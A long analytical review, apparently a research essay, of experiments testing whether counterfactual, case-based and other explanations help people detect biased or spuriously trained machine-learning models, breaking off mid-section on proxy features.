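# Do examples and counterfactual explanations help people detect unfair or spuriously trained models?

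## What there is to detect, and what counts as detecting it

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to predict who will repay a loan, which scan shows a disease, or which defendant will offend again. A model learns from past cases, and it may learn to rely on the wrong things, such as an applicant's race or a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Many models are too complicated for anyone to tell what they have learned by inspecting them. Researchers have therefore developed post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training and without changing the model. This field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its advocates often argue that a person who sees an explanation will notice when a model is unfair or has learned the wrong thing, but that claim has to be tested by experiment.

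A reviewer at a lender may have to approve or reject a model before it goes into service. She has its predictions for some past applicants, its accuracy and perhaps an explanation of each prediction. The accuracy is not enough to decide on. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model which predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted that everybody would pass would be right 94.8% of the time, but a reviewer who did not know this could easily be impressed by 93.7%.

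### Three faults

The bar-exam model directly uses a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that the decision should not depend on. A single case can be tested for this by changing only that attribute and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the case is called a flip case. Every Black man in the bar-exam data is a flip case.

A model can still be unfair after the protected attribute is deleted from its inputs, because it may use a proxy feature, which is a permitted input that carries information about that attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give as examples zip code for race, length of credit history for age and university attended for gender (attending a women's college almost completely reveals gender). The flip test does not work here because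 there is no gender field to flip. Proxies also require judgement in a way that direct use of a protected attribute mostly does not. A long credit history is a sign of age, but it is also evidence of how a person repays debts, and the reviewer has to decide whether that evidence justifies using a feature that also indicates age.

A spurious signal is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. It need not involve a protected group. Suppose most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a tag in the corner of the image. A model can score well by relying on the tag. It will keep scoring well on any test set drawn from the same hospitals but fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

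Whether any of these is a fault is partly a value judgment, and people disagree about it. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, point out that using a protected attribute can be defensible. Some families can pay for coaching and for retaking a test, so the same test score may predict success at college differently in different groups, and a model that knows the group can adjust for this. This disagreement matters in experiments because a participant who sees that a model uses gender, and finds this acceptable, will rate the model as fair without having missed anything. Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, therefore plan to check that their participants would be troubled by the unfairness if they knew of it.

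### One refusal, explained four ways

A hypothetical loan applicant earns $41,000 a year, owes $9,000, and has four years of credit history and a degree from a women's college. The form does not ask for her gender. The model gives her a score of 0.46, and the lender refuses everyone below 0.50.

A feature attribution assigns each input a score for its contribution to the prediction. If the model gives the average applicant 0.59, this applicant's attributions might be −0.11 for college, −0.06 for credit history, −0.04 for debt and +0.08 for income, which brings her total to 0.46. The reviewer can see that college weighed most, but the list doesn't show whether college is linked to gender or whether a graduate of another college would have got the loan. Deck and colleagues also note that LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of computing attributions, do not account for correlations between inputs,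 so a low score for a protected attribute does not guarantee equal treatment between groups.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that she would have been approved with a degree from a mixed university, or with an income of $46,000. The first explanation strongly suggests that the model is unfair. But each explanation describes only one change that would have been enough for this applicant, and there are usually many. A lender who gave her only the income explanation would be accurate but would hide the unfairness. Sensitivity-based explanations, which a program finds by altering one feature at a time, also miss any pair of changes that works only in combination.

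Case-based explanations justify a prediction with similar past cases and their outcomes. For example, a reviewer might be told that two of the three earlier applicants most like this one defaulted. This may well persuade the reviewer, but it contains no information about which features the model used. In the version that Schoeffer and Kuehl propose, a program finds the applicant in the training data whose features are closest to the current applicant's. The result is the same whether the model is fair or unfair, so it can't help anyone tell the two apart. Correll and colleagues deliberately exploited this weakness. Beside each candidate, they showed the real exam results of the three most similar candidates instead of the model's predictions for them. This helped conceal that the model predicts every Black man will fail, when only a fraction of them had failed.

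The last kind, a training-point ranking, lists the training examples that most affected the prediction. One could measure an example's effect by removing it, retraining the model and seeing how far the prediction moves. Since this is slow, researchers often estimate the effect with influence functions, which avoid the retraining. For the refused applicant, the top of the list might be five old unpaid loans, four of them to graduates of her college. This gives the reviewer a hint of which examples led the model to count the college against applicants. But the reviewer must still work out alone what the loans have in common, and all five borrowers may also have had short credit histories.

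Two further kinds occur in the experiments. Demographic explanations give the outcomes of everyone in the applicant's age group, income band and so on. Concept-based explanations, mostly for images, measure or display how far a prediction depends on something a person would recognise, such as stripes. (With images, a feature attribution usually takes the form of a heat map over the pixels.)

### What studies count as success

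Experimenters have counted at least four different things as finding a fault, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest measure to collect is a fairness rating. In *Explaining Models* (2019), for instance, Dodge, Liao and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 7 how fairly software had reached a criminal risk prediction. Schoeffer and Kuehl think a single question is too crude and would ask separately about the outcome, the procedure, the respect shown to applicants and the quality of the information. Even a careful rating is still an opinion about fairness, and it may reflect a fault in the model, the participant's view of computers in general, or sympathy for a rejected applicant.

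A recommendation to deploy the model or hold it back is closer to the reviewer's actual job, but it depends on more than whether she detects a fault. She may approve a model she knows is flawed because the loan officers it would replace are worse, or reject one without the fault because it is not accurate enough.

Naming the feature a model relies on is a much harder test, as the bar-exam experiment suggests. Correll and colleagues divided 83 people into three groups. Of the 28 who saw the least information, 12 reported some problem with race or gender. But across all three groups, only three participants showed even a partial understanding of which inputs mattered (two of them mentioned race and family income), and none gave a fully correct answer. A vague unease about race would have been enough for a participant to give a low fairness rating, but not for a developer to know what to repair.

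Finally, a study may look at whether people correct the model's decisions. Goyal and colleagues showed participants ten loan applicants at a time, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, and the participants then made their own forecasts. If their forecasts are more even between women and men than the model's, they have corrected some of its bias. This outcome matters most to applicants, but by itself it is weak evidence of detection, because someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would also treat both groups evenly on average. People can also detect a bias without correcting it. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which what people reported about a system did not match how they acted on its advice.

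Decisions can improve even when the explanation contains nothing to detect. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which the researchers had no access to the commercial model behind the risk scores and made up the explanations with random-number generators. Such a study can show how people respond to a display that flags bias, but not that they found a fault in a model, because the display held no information about one.

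### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

Much of the research on explanations and fairness has aimed to make people feel that a system treats them fairly, which differs from the reviewer's aim of detecting unfairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) still describes explanations as a key mechanism for enhancing perceived fairness. Schoeffer and Kuehl object that aiming to enhance perceived fairness assumes the system is fair. If it is unfair, an explanation should reveal that and lower people's opinion of the system. An explanation that raises people's opinion of every system is merely persuasive. Their criterion is that perceptions of fairness should increase if and only if the system is fair.

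To test this, the paper proposes an experiment with two lending models trained on 480 real loan applications. One must approve men and women at equal rates, and the other decides solely, or almost solely, by gender. Each participant sees refusals from one model, explained in one style. A style passes if people rate the fair model clearly higher than the unfair one. The paper reports no results, but its logic applies to every experiment on the subject, since a study that includes only a faulty model cannot show detection.

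An invented example shows why. A hit means a reviewer flags a faulty model, and a false alarm means she flags a sound one. Separate groups of 100 reviewers each judge one model, with predictions only, with explanation A, or with explanation B.

| | Flag the faulty model | Flag the sound model | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 points | 0.76 | 0.90 |
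| Explanation A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Explanation B | 50 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 38 points | 1.17 | 0.59 |

A adds 30 flags to both the faulty and the sound model, so the gap between them stays at 20 points. Reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling the models apart. B widens the gap to 38 points. A researcher who tested only the faulty model would report that A doubles the rate of detection and beats B.

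The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which treats a judge as someone who reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how far apart faulty and sound models look to the judge. (It is usually called sensitivity, but it is unrelated to sensitivity-based explanations.) The criterion c is the judge's threshold, and a high value means that the judge wants a lot of evidence before flagging a model. Explanation A moves c from 0.90 to zero. It also lowers d′, although the gap in percentage points is unchanged, because 10% and 30% are farther apart along the bell curve's axis than 40% and 60%. If reviewers with predictions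 only had been told to flag models more readily, until they flagged 60 of 100 faulty models, the formulas predict that they would also have flagged about 31 of 100 sound ones, compared with 40 under A. The calculation treats a crowd as a single observer with bell-shaped evidence, so I would not rely much on the second decimal, but it suggests that a lender who wants more suspicious reviewers can get them with fewer false alarms by asking them to be more suspicious than by showing them A.

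False alarms matter even more when most models are sound. Suppose 1,000 models are each reviewed by one person, and 100 of the models are faulty. With predictions only, reviewers flag 30 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so one flag in four is correct. With A, they flag 60 faulty and 360 sound models, so one in seven is correct. With B, they flag 50 faulty and 108 sound models, so nearly one in three is correct.

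The threshold for rejecting can shift without any improvement in detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. The models caught nearly every error at every level of detail. But as the account grew longer, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. This result cannot be carried over to a human reviewer of a lending model, because the overseers were not people and were always shown the evidence against each bad recommendation. However, Chen and colleagues also cite decades of research on human operators in which decision aids moved the threshold without changing how well the operators could tell signal from noise.

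Extra information can also make people more lenient. In the bar-exam experiment, participants who saw accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and similar past candidates went along with the model in 82.6% of cases, against 69.5% in the other two groups. All the added information was correct, and none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Correll and colleagues rightly call the resulting trust unjustified, given what the model does. But their experiment didn't include a sound model, so it is unclear whether the extra information made discrimination harder to see or would have raised trust in any model.

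Explanation B would fail a strict reading of Schoeffer and Kuehl's criterion, because flags on the sound model rose from 10 to 12. That seems too severe, since a reviewer would gladly accept two more false alarms for 20 more hits, and a difference of two in a hundred could easily be chance. Their working test, whether people rate the fair model above the unfair one, is more useful, provided that the difference in ratings is also compared with what it would have been without the explanation.

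That is what the control group that sees only predictions is for. Predictions alone can reveal a fault. A reviewer who sees that the only bar candidates marked down are Black men needs no further help. If the invented experiment had left out its top row, the 20-point gap under A would have looked like a modest success. The control group must also see what the model decided and about whom, for both the faulty model and the sound one. Schoeffer and Kuehl plan a control group that reads only a short text in which a company refuses somebody a loan. This would show whether an explanation raises or lowers ratings, but not how much people could have worked out from the decisions. The group with the least information in the bar-exam experiment comes closer, since it saw the candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a line on where the model came from. It reported more problems with race and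 gender than either group that was given more information.

These experiments therefore need many participants. With 100 people in each group, the 18-point advantage of B over predictions alone has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With 28 per group, as in the bar-exam experiment, the margin would be 30 points, and B's real benefit would be indistinguishable from chance.

### How often anyone has checked

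Most publications that claim explanations benefit fairness have not studied people. Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness, from a search that ran to September 2022, and sorted their claims into seven types, including that explanations enable people to report on a model's fairness, to trace the sources of unfairness, and to judge for themselves whether a system is fair. Of these articles, 84 evaluated a technique or a model on data and 76 were conceptual (a few did both). Only 29, about one in six, included a study with human participants.

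Even 29 overstates the number of studies relevant here. It includes interviews as well as experiments, and Deck and colleagues note that the quantitative studies mostly tested hypotheses about perceptions of fairness, the first of the four outcomes above. The count does not show how many studies compared a faulty model with a sound one. Better experiments have appeared since 2022, but people have made the general claim without waiting for them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, lists among the benefits of explanations that they can uncover bias and so ensure decisions that are fair to everyone, whatever their gender or race.

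## Checking single decisions for use of a protected attribute

The flip test checks whether a decision would have been different if the person had been of another race or gender. A sensitivity-based counterfactual can show this directly, though only for some people, while a case-based explanation gives indirect evidence at best. Both kinds of explanation are easy to produce for tabular data, where each person is a row of recorded features, and several experiments have compared them.

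### How a program generates each explanation

Take an invented model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the defendant's features to get a number called the log-odds, and then turns that number into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The model starts each defendant at log-odds of −0.80 and predicts that they will reoffend if their total is above zero, which means a probability above 0.50. A felony charge adds 0.20, one to three prior convictions add 0.50, and being Black adds 0.18. Being under 30 adds 0.77, being in one's thirties adds nothing, and being in one's forties subtracts 0.30.

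A Black man in his thirties with a felony charge and two prior convictions therefore has log-odds of 0.08 and a probability of 0.52. A Black man of 25 with the same record has log-odds of 0.85 and a probability of 0.70. The model predicts that both will reoffend.

To write a sensitivity-based explanation, a program changes one feature, keeps the others fixed and reruns the model. It tries different values of that feature until the prediction changes, and records the value that changed it. Then it restores the original value and moves on to the next feature. For these two men it would find the following probabilities.

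| Change | Man in his thirties | Man of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Black to white | 0.475 (flips) | 0.66 |
| Felony to misdemeanour | 0.47 (flips) | 0.66 |
| Two prior convictions to none | 0.40 (flips) | 0.59 |
| Age to forties | 0.45 (flips) | 0.45 (flips) |

The older man's explanation includes the statement that the model would have predicted he would not reoffend if he had been white. The younger man's explanation mentions only his age, even though the model added the same 0.18 to both men's scores.

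An attribute with this weight can flip the prediction only for a Black defendant whose probability lies between 0.50 and about 0.545, or for a white defendant between about 0.455 and 0.50. Race still raises the 25-year-old man's score by four percentage points, which makes him look more dangerous if the judge sees the score and not just a yes or no. Race can also change his prediction in combination with other features. With no prior convictions and a misdemeanour charge, his probability would be 0.54, still above the 0.50 cutoff, but if he were also white it would be 0.49. A program that changes one feature at a time never tests this combination.

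A case-based explanation looks up the closest person in the training data, so it needs no further runs of the model. When the features are few and coarse, many people often match the defendant exactly, and the program can report how many of them had the outcome that the model predicted, for example 12 out of 22. If race is one of the features, all the exact matches have the defendant's race. For a Black defendant, the reviewer sees 22 Black men but doesn't learn what the model predicts for a white man with the same record, which is the comparison she needs.

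A related problem affects prototypes, training examples that a program picks as typical to represent the model's overall behaviour. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes drawn mostly from the majority group may be uninformative for people in a minority.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

The man in his thirties had four counterfactuals, and most programs would report only one of them. A program that looks for the smallest change might well report a change of race. A program restricted to changes that the person could make would leave race out, because people can't change their race. That restriction is sensible in a letter to a rejected applicant, but it means the explanation can't be used to check for racial discrimination.

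Some methods report a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. Participants saw either no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. Only those who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation (for single counterfactuals, p = 0.079). But when participants predicted the system's estimates for new houses, no group did better than another. This second task is closer to the reviewer's job, because someone who knows what a model relies on should be able to predict what it will do next. In the last part of the experiment, the people who had seen ranges chose to rely on the system more often,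 although they were no better at predicting it.

The experiment was about house prices, which raise no question of fairness, so it does not show whether ranges would help anyone find a protected attribute. It does weaken the assumption that counterfactuals generally make a model understandable. Röber and colleagues cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals included any evaluation with users.

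People also infer things from a counterfactual that it does not state. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of a model that assesses the risk of a chronic disease. According to one counterfactual, a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. This does not show how important glucose and body mass index are compared with the other five measurements. Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. 53% correctly judged the statement about what the explanation had said, but only 39% recognised that they could not infer the one about the importance of the two features, slightly more than the third expected from guessing. Across the explanations, people who wrongly thought they could infer unstated information were more confident than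 those who recognised that they could not.

Fewer people over-read counterfactuals than feature importance charts, though more people understood the charts. Over-reading a counterfactual is still a serious error for a reviewer. If she assumes that the features it mentions are the important ones, she will take the absence of race as a sign that race was unimportant, which would be wrong for the man of 25. Xuan and colleagues did not test this inference about absent features, but a participant in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, described below, made almost the same mistake. After reading a sensitivity-based explanation from a model that did use race, this participant judged the rationale "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

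### Four styles with no model behind them

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, sorted the explanation methods then available into four styles, which later experiments adopted. The styles are input influence (a feature attribution), sensitivity-based, case-based and demographic. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for fictional people who had received unfavorable decisions from a computer. In one scenario, a driver named Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. Her case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer of similar age and habits, who had an accident the following year. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about, for example, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

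Nineteen people talked through such cases in a laboratory. Several disliked judging anyone by other people's records, and one objected that an employee's poor performance after promotion was no reason to expect the same of a colleague, since other things could have influenced it. Participants liked sensitivity-based explanations that suggested something they could change, such as asking for a smaller loan. They liked the advice, so this preference would not carry over to a counterfactual about a protected attribute, which suggests no such change. One participant remarked in another context that "you don't choose your gender".

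Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In the second, 65 people read about four lenders or four insurers that had turned down the same person, each giving a different style of explanation. This time, case-based explanations made decisions seem less fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity-based ones. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and attend to the case itself, and they conclude that there may be no best style.

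A reviewer with one explanation tool sees only one style of explanation, as each of the 325 participants did. Neither experiment could test whether a style helps people find a fault, because the explanations didn't come from a model. The results are evidence only about which explanations make people uneasy.

### Six defendants and two models

To overcome this limitation, Dodge and colleagues generated the same four styles from real models. They used public data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, collected in connection with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending for judges. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS frequently overestimated the risk of Black defendants. Dodge and colleagues did not have COMPAS, so they trained their own logistic regression on five features: race, age, severity of the charge, number of prior convictions, and whether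 the defendant had juvenile convictions.

The model trained on the raw data had a weight of 0.177 for race, which raises a Black defendant's odds of being predicted to reoffend by about 19%. A second model was trained on data that a program had altered to weaken the influence of race, with penalties to limit how much it changed each person's record. Its weight for race was −0.036. The two models' accuracies were 67.1% and 67.6%, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by accuracy.

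The study assigned each of 160 American crowdworkers to one model and one style of explanation, with 20 people in each of the eight combinations. Each participant saw six defendants in random order, two of whom were flip cases. Dodge and colleagues call these cases "disparate impact", a term that in law usually refers to effects on a whole group. For each defendant, participants first made their own prediction. Then they saw the model's prediction with its explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

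Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the debiased one, and flip cases as less fair than other cases. Both differences were statistically significant. The gap between flip cases and other cases was wider under local explanations (sensitivity-based and case-based), which concern a single decision, than under global explanations (input influence and demographic), which describe the model or its data as a whole. Dodge and colleagues conclude that local explanations are better at exposing unfairness in particular cases.

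This conclusion is reasonable for particular cases, but it is not a conclusion about finding biased models. The input influence display showed the weight of race beside every decision as a string of plus or minus signs. The weight was the same in flip cases and others, so the display should not be expected to help people tell them apart. It does show whether the model uses race. One participant who saw it for the debiased model rightly noted that "it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions". For a reviewer who must approve or reject a model, the relevant gap is between the raw and debiased models. The first analysis does not report that any explanation style widened this gap more than the others.

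The experiment also had no group that saw predictions alone, so it can only rank the four styles against each other.

### What the ratings responded to

Dodge and colleagues expected sensitivity-based explanations to widen the gap between flip cases and other cases, especially for the raw model. They found no evidence of this three-way interaction (p = 0.66).

Race decides the flip cases, but they also lie close to the decision boundary, where the evidence for either prediction is thin. The raw model's confidence in these cases averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%, as a weight of 0.177 implies. A case-based explanation shows how thin the evidence is, because about half of the matching defendants did the opposite of what the model predicts. A participant could rate such a decision lower for that reason, without considering race.

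The debiased model should help to separate the two reasons, since it gives race much less weight. But its confidence in its flip cases was almost exactly 50%, where even a weight of 0.036 can change the prediction. A sensitivity-based explanation would then contain the same sentence about race as for the raw model, because it reports that race made the difference but not how much weight race had. A reviewer who treats a single flip as proof of serious bias may raise a false alarm about a nearly sound model. The p-value of 0.66 is therefore compatible with participants reacting mainly to weak evidence, and also with participants objecting to race under both models. Twenty people in each combination may have been too few to tell.

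The evidence for differences between explanation styles is also weak. The size of the gap differed between sensitivity-based and input influence explanations with p = 0.02. The p-value was 0.07 both for sensitivity-based versus demographic explanations and for case-based versus input influence explanations. Dodge and colleagues call these last two differences marginally significant and count them as support. Four styles make six possible pairs, and the usual correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, which none of these meets. A single planned comparison of the two local styles with the two global ones would have tested their claim more fairly.

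### Whether people object to race in the first place

Participants also rated whether considering race in predicting criminal risk was fair, harmful or ethical, among other things. Of these participants, 33.1% regarded it as fair or were neutral. This group did not rate the raw model as less fair than the debiased one, but they may still have understood that the raw model used race. All participants passed a check that asked them to pick out a feature the software did not use, so they had evidently read the list of inputs.

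When Dodge and colleagues added these views to the analysis, the three-way interaction became significant (p = 0.03). They interpret this to mean that a sensitivity-based explanation exposes the use of race most effectively, but only to people who think that using race is unfair. This is plausible, almost obvious, since telling people that a man would have received a better prediction if he were white will alarm those who object to that and leave others unmoved. In the comments, one participant called such a case "racial profiling".

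The statistical evidence for this plausible interpretation is limited. Dodge and colleagues measured three personal characteristics (views on race, views on machine learning, and how much people enjoy thinking hard), started with complicated interactions for each, and removed those that were not significant. An analysis that allows so many choices of model will often produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The claim about views on race depends on a four-way interaction with p = 0.05. About 107 people thought the use of race was unfair, so roughly 13 of them were in the group that matters most for the claim, which saw the raw model with sensitivity-based explanations.

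When an analysis lets views on race interact with everything else, the estimate of the three-way interaction normally applies to a person who scores zero on the scale of those views, unless the analyst shifts the scale first. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with low scores for those who found the use of race unfair, and the paper mentions no shift. If there was none, the p-value of 0.03 is for the interaction estimated for someone more opposed to the use of race than any participant could be.

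Dodge and colleagues also asked about participants' "prior positions" on using race only after they had finished the six cases. Someone who had just read twice that a defendant's race changed his prediction might well have come to think worse of using race. The explanation could then have shaped the views that are supposed to account for its effect. Researchers repeating the study should ask for these views some days before the cases, and should ask separately whether the prediction depended on race and whether that is acceptable.

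Participants' views on machine learning had a clearer effect. Those who approved of using it for decisions gave higher fairness ratings (F = 17.31, p < 0.001). Ratings were more strongly associated with these views than with whether the model was raw or debiased (F = 4.68, p = 0.03). If a lender collects fairness ratings from staff, the results may depend more on which staff it asks than on the model.

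### Why similar cases look unfair

Across both models, case-based explanations received lower fairness ratings than the two global styles, input influence (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08). These differences were again only marginally significant, but they agree with what Binns and colleagues found when people saw the styles side by side.

A good reason for this is that many of the explanations gave little or no support to the model's prediction. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the training cases with identical features had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which is weak support. (The two groups overlap for shares between 45% and 50%.) One participant complained that a defendant was "compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely more than half had reoffended.

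A contradiction of this kind can arise by chance in a small sample, so it is not evidence that the model is faulty. The five features allow 200 combinations, so the 4,222 training cases provide an average of about 21 people for each. A logistic regression estimates one weight for each category from everyone at once, so its prediction for a combination draws on thousands of people who do not share it. Suppose it gives a certain group a 55% probability of reoffending and this is exactly right. In a sample of 22 people from that group, there is still about a one-in-four chance that fewer than half reoffended.

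The lower ratings for case-based explanations should not count as evidence that these explanations help people detect unfairness, because people became more critical of the debiased model as well as the raw one. In signal detection terms, this pattern is consistent with a lower threshold for complaint.

### How many decisions a reviewer would have to read

The participants saw two flip cases in every six defendants because Dodge and colleagues put them there. In the data they are much rarer. Dodge and colleagues found 23 flip cases and 992 others, so a defendant picked at random has a 2.3% chance of being one. (They give the size of the test set as 1,056, but the sums come out nearly the same with that figure.) The chance that a random set of six includes at least one flip case is

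1 − (1 − 23/1015)^6 ≈ 0.13

A reviewer who reads six sensitivity-based explanations will therefore find no mention of a flip by race about 87 times out of 100, although the model uses race in every decision. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip case she needs n cases, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 23/1015) ≈ 131

The participants took 18 minutes on average to review six cases and answer the accompanying questions. At that pace, 131 cases would take about six and a half hours. The reviewer would also have to notice the one explanation that mentioned race and realise that it was more than an oddity. The experiment showed flip cases about 15 times as often as she would meet them, so its results are evidence of how people react to a flip they are shown, not of how likely they are to come across one.

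How soon a reviewer meets a flip case depends on the weight the model gives the attribute. With the bar-exam model, she would meet one soon. Checking single decisions is therefore a fairly good way to find gross discrimination but a poor way to find milder discrimination, which may still affect thousands of people. She can improve her chances by reading the cases closest to the boundary, where all the flips must be, or she can have a program change race in every record, which requires no explanations.

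Another option is to show a description of the whole model beside each decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* developed such a display through discussions with pilot participants, who wanted to know how much bias there was and in which direction. A horizontal bar for each feature shows how much it contributes to bias across the model, and a pop-up note describes the consequences for the people affected. An accurate bar for race would be equally visible beside the man at 0.52 and the man at 0.70. However, the bars in that experiment were made up, so it is still unknown whether people would find a real fault by using them.

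### Fair and unfair systems since 2019

Few later experiments have directly compared explanations of a fair and an unfair system. *Is This System Biased?* (Jussupow, Meza Martínez and colleagues, 2021) did, measuring 339 people's trust in a system that forecasts whether loans will be repaid. One group saw explanations from a gender-biased version, another saw explanations from a neutral version, and the third saw a system without explanations. Only participants with moderate or high "stigma consciousness", meaning awareness of gender stereotypes in society, found the biased system untrustworthy. Those with low awareness trusted it more than the system without explanations because it seemed more transparent.

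Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describes these as opposite effects of the same explanation, which can raise trust by making a system look open and lower it by revealing a bias. An average over all participants would hide both effects. The finding resembles the one about views on race in the experiment by Dodge and colleagues. It comes from a larger sample with different participants and a different attribute, so the two studies together make the general idea more credible than either does alone. But it has the same ambiguity, because measuring trust doesn't show whether participants with low stigma consciousness overlooked the role of gender or saw it and accepted it as sound statistics.

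The bar-exam experiment tested an extreme case of discrimination, a model that failed every Black man. Correll and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair the model was with respect to race. Those with the least information gave it 3.9 on average, while both groups with more information gave it 4.8 (p = 0.035), which is on the fair side of the scale. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings for gender, bias in general or ethics. With one significant result out of four, the evidence that extra information raised perceived fairness is suggestive at best. The participants' overall leniency is more striking. Correll and colleagues counted 19 instances in which participants explicitly described the model as fair, including one who wrote that it had "no racial or gender bias".

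De Zoeten and Ernst (2025), in *Exploring Trust in Explainable AI Systems*, changed the displayed gender of the people whom a system matched into travel groups and found no significant effect on how much their 188 participants trusted the explained system. This change did not alter how fair the system was, so the result provides little evidence about whether explanations help people detect unfairness.

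*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) comes closest to putting participants in the position of a blinded reviewer, who does not know which fault to look for. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In the middle 20 rounds, an assistant recommended one of the two. In the 14 of these rounds that paired a man with a woman, it always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half, regardless of the scores. Some participants also received a counterfactual, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

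At the end, Kuhl and Bush asked whether participants had noticed anything about the assistant, and only 8 of 294 mentioned any systematic bias. The recommendations alone were ample evidence of it, since an assistant that ignored gender and chose by coin toss would favour the same gender all 14 times only about once in 8,000 attempts. Inattention alone does not explain this, because 51 participants offered theories about how the assistant worked, such as that it favoured education or the candidate on the left. The question was optional and about a third gave no substantive answer, so a few more may have noticed the bias and not reported it. The rate is still very low, and it contrasts sharply with the experiments in which the explanation names the protected attribute.

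The explanations did affect later choices. In the last 20 rounds, without the assistant, people who had received bare recommendations tended to favour the same gender as the assistant had, while people who had received counterfactuals tended to favour the other gender (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). Kuhl and Bush suspect an unconscious resistance to the bias. Alternatively, repeatedly reading how close the rejected women had come to succeeding may have made women look like good candidates. The analysis covers only 130 participants and only the pairs with equal total scores, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. All versions of the assistant were biased, so the experiment also could not measure a false-alarm rate.

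The counterfactuals in this experiment were false, because the assistant followed gender alone for pairs of a man and a woman, and a better education score would not have changed its recommendation. Kuhl and Bush wrote the sentences by finding a feature on which the rejected candidate scored lower, without checking whether changing it would matter. A sensitivity-based program would have raised the education score, rerun the assistant, and discarded the sentence because the recommendation stayed the same. The low detection rate therefore applies to misleading explanations, not to counterfactuals that a program has verified. But participants could not tell which kind they were given, and neither can a reviewer who gets her explanations from the firm that sells the model, unless she can change the inputs and rerun the model herself.

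## Proxy features, and whether noticing bias changes decisions

If a lender removes gender from its application form, its model may still treat women worse than men, but a reviewer can no longer change an applicant's gender to see whether the decision changes. No explanation will mention gender either.

### A model with no gender field

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from women and 100 from men. Forty of the women went to women's colleges, and everyone else went to mixed ones. Among both women and men, and at both kinds of college, 30% of applicants have strong finances, 40% middling and 30% weak. The lender's model approves everyone with strong finances, refuses everyone with weak finances, and approves people with middling finances only if they went to a mixed college.

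| | Applicants | Strong | Middling | Weak | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, women's college | 40 | 12 approved | 16 refused | 12 refused | 12 |
| Women, mixed college | 60 | 18 approved | 24 approved | 18 refused | 42 |
| Men, mixed college | 100 | 30 approved | 40 approved | 30 refused | 70 |

The model approves 54 of the women and 70 of the men. It therefore lacks demographic parity, which means approving both groups at the same rate. Goyal and colleagues measure parity as a ratio:

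parity = approval rate for women / approval rate for men

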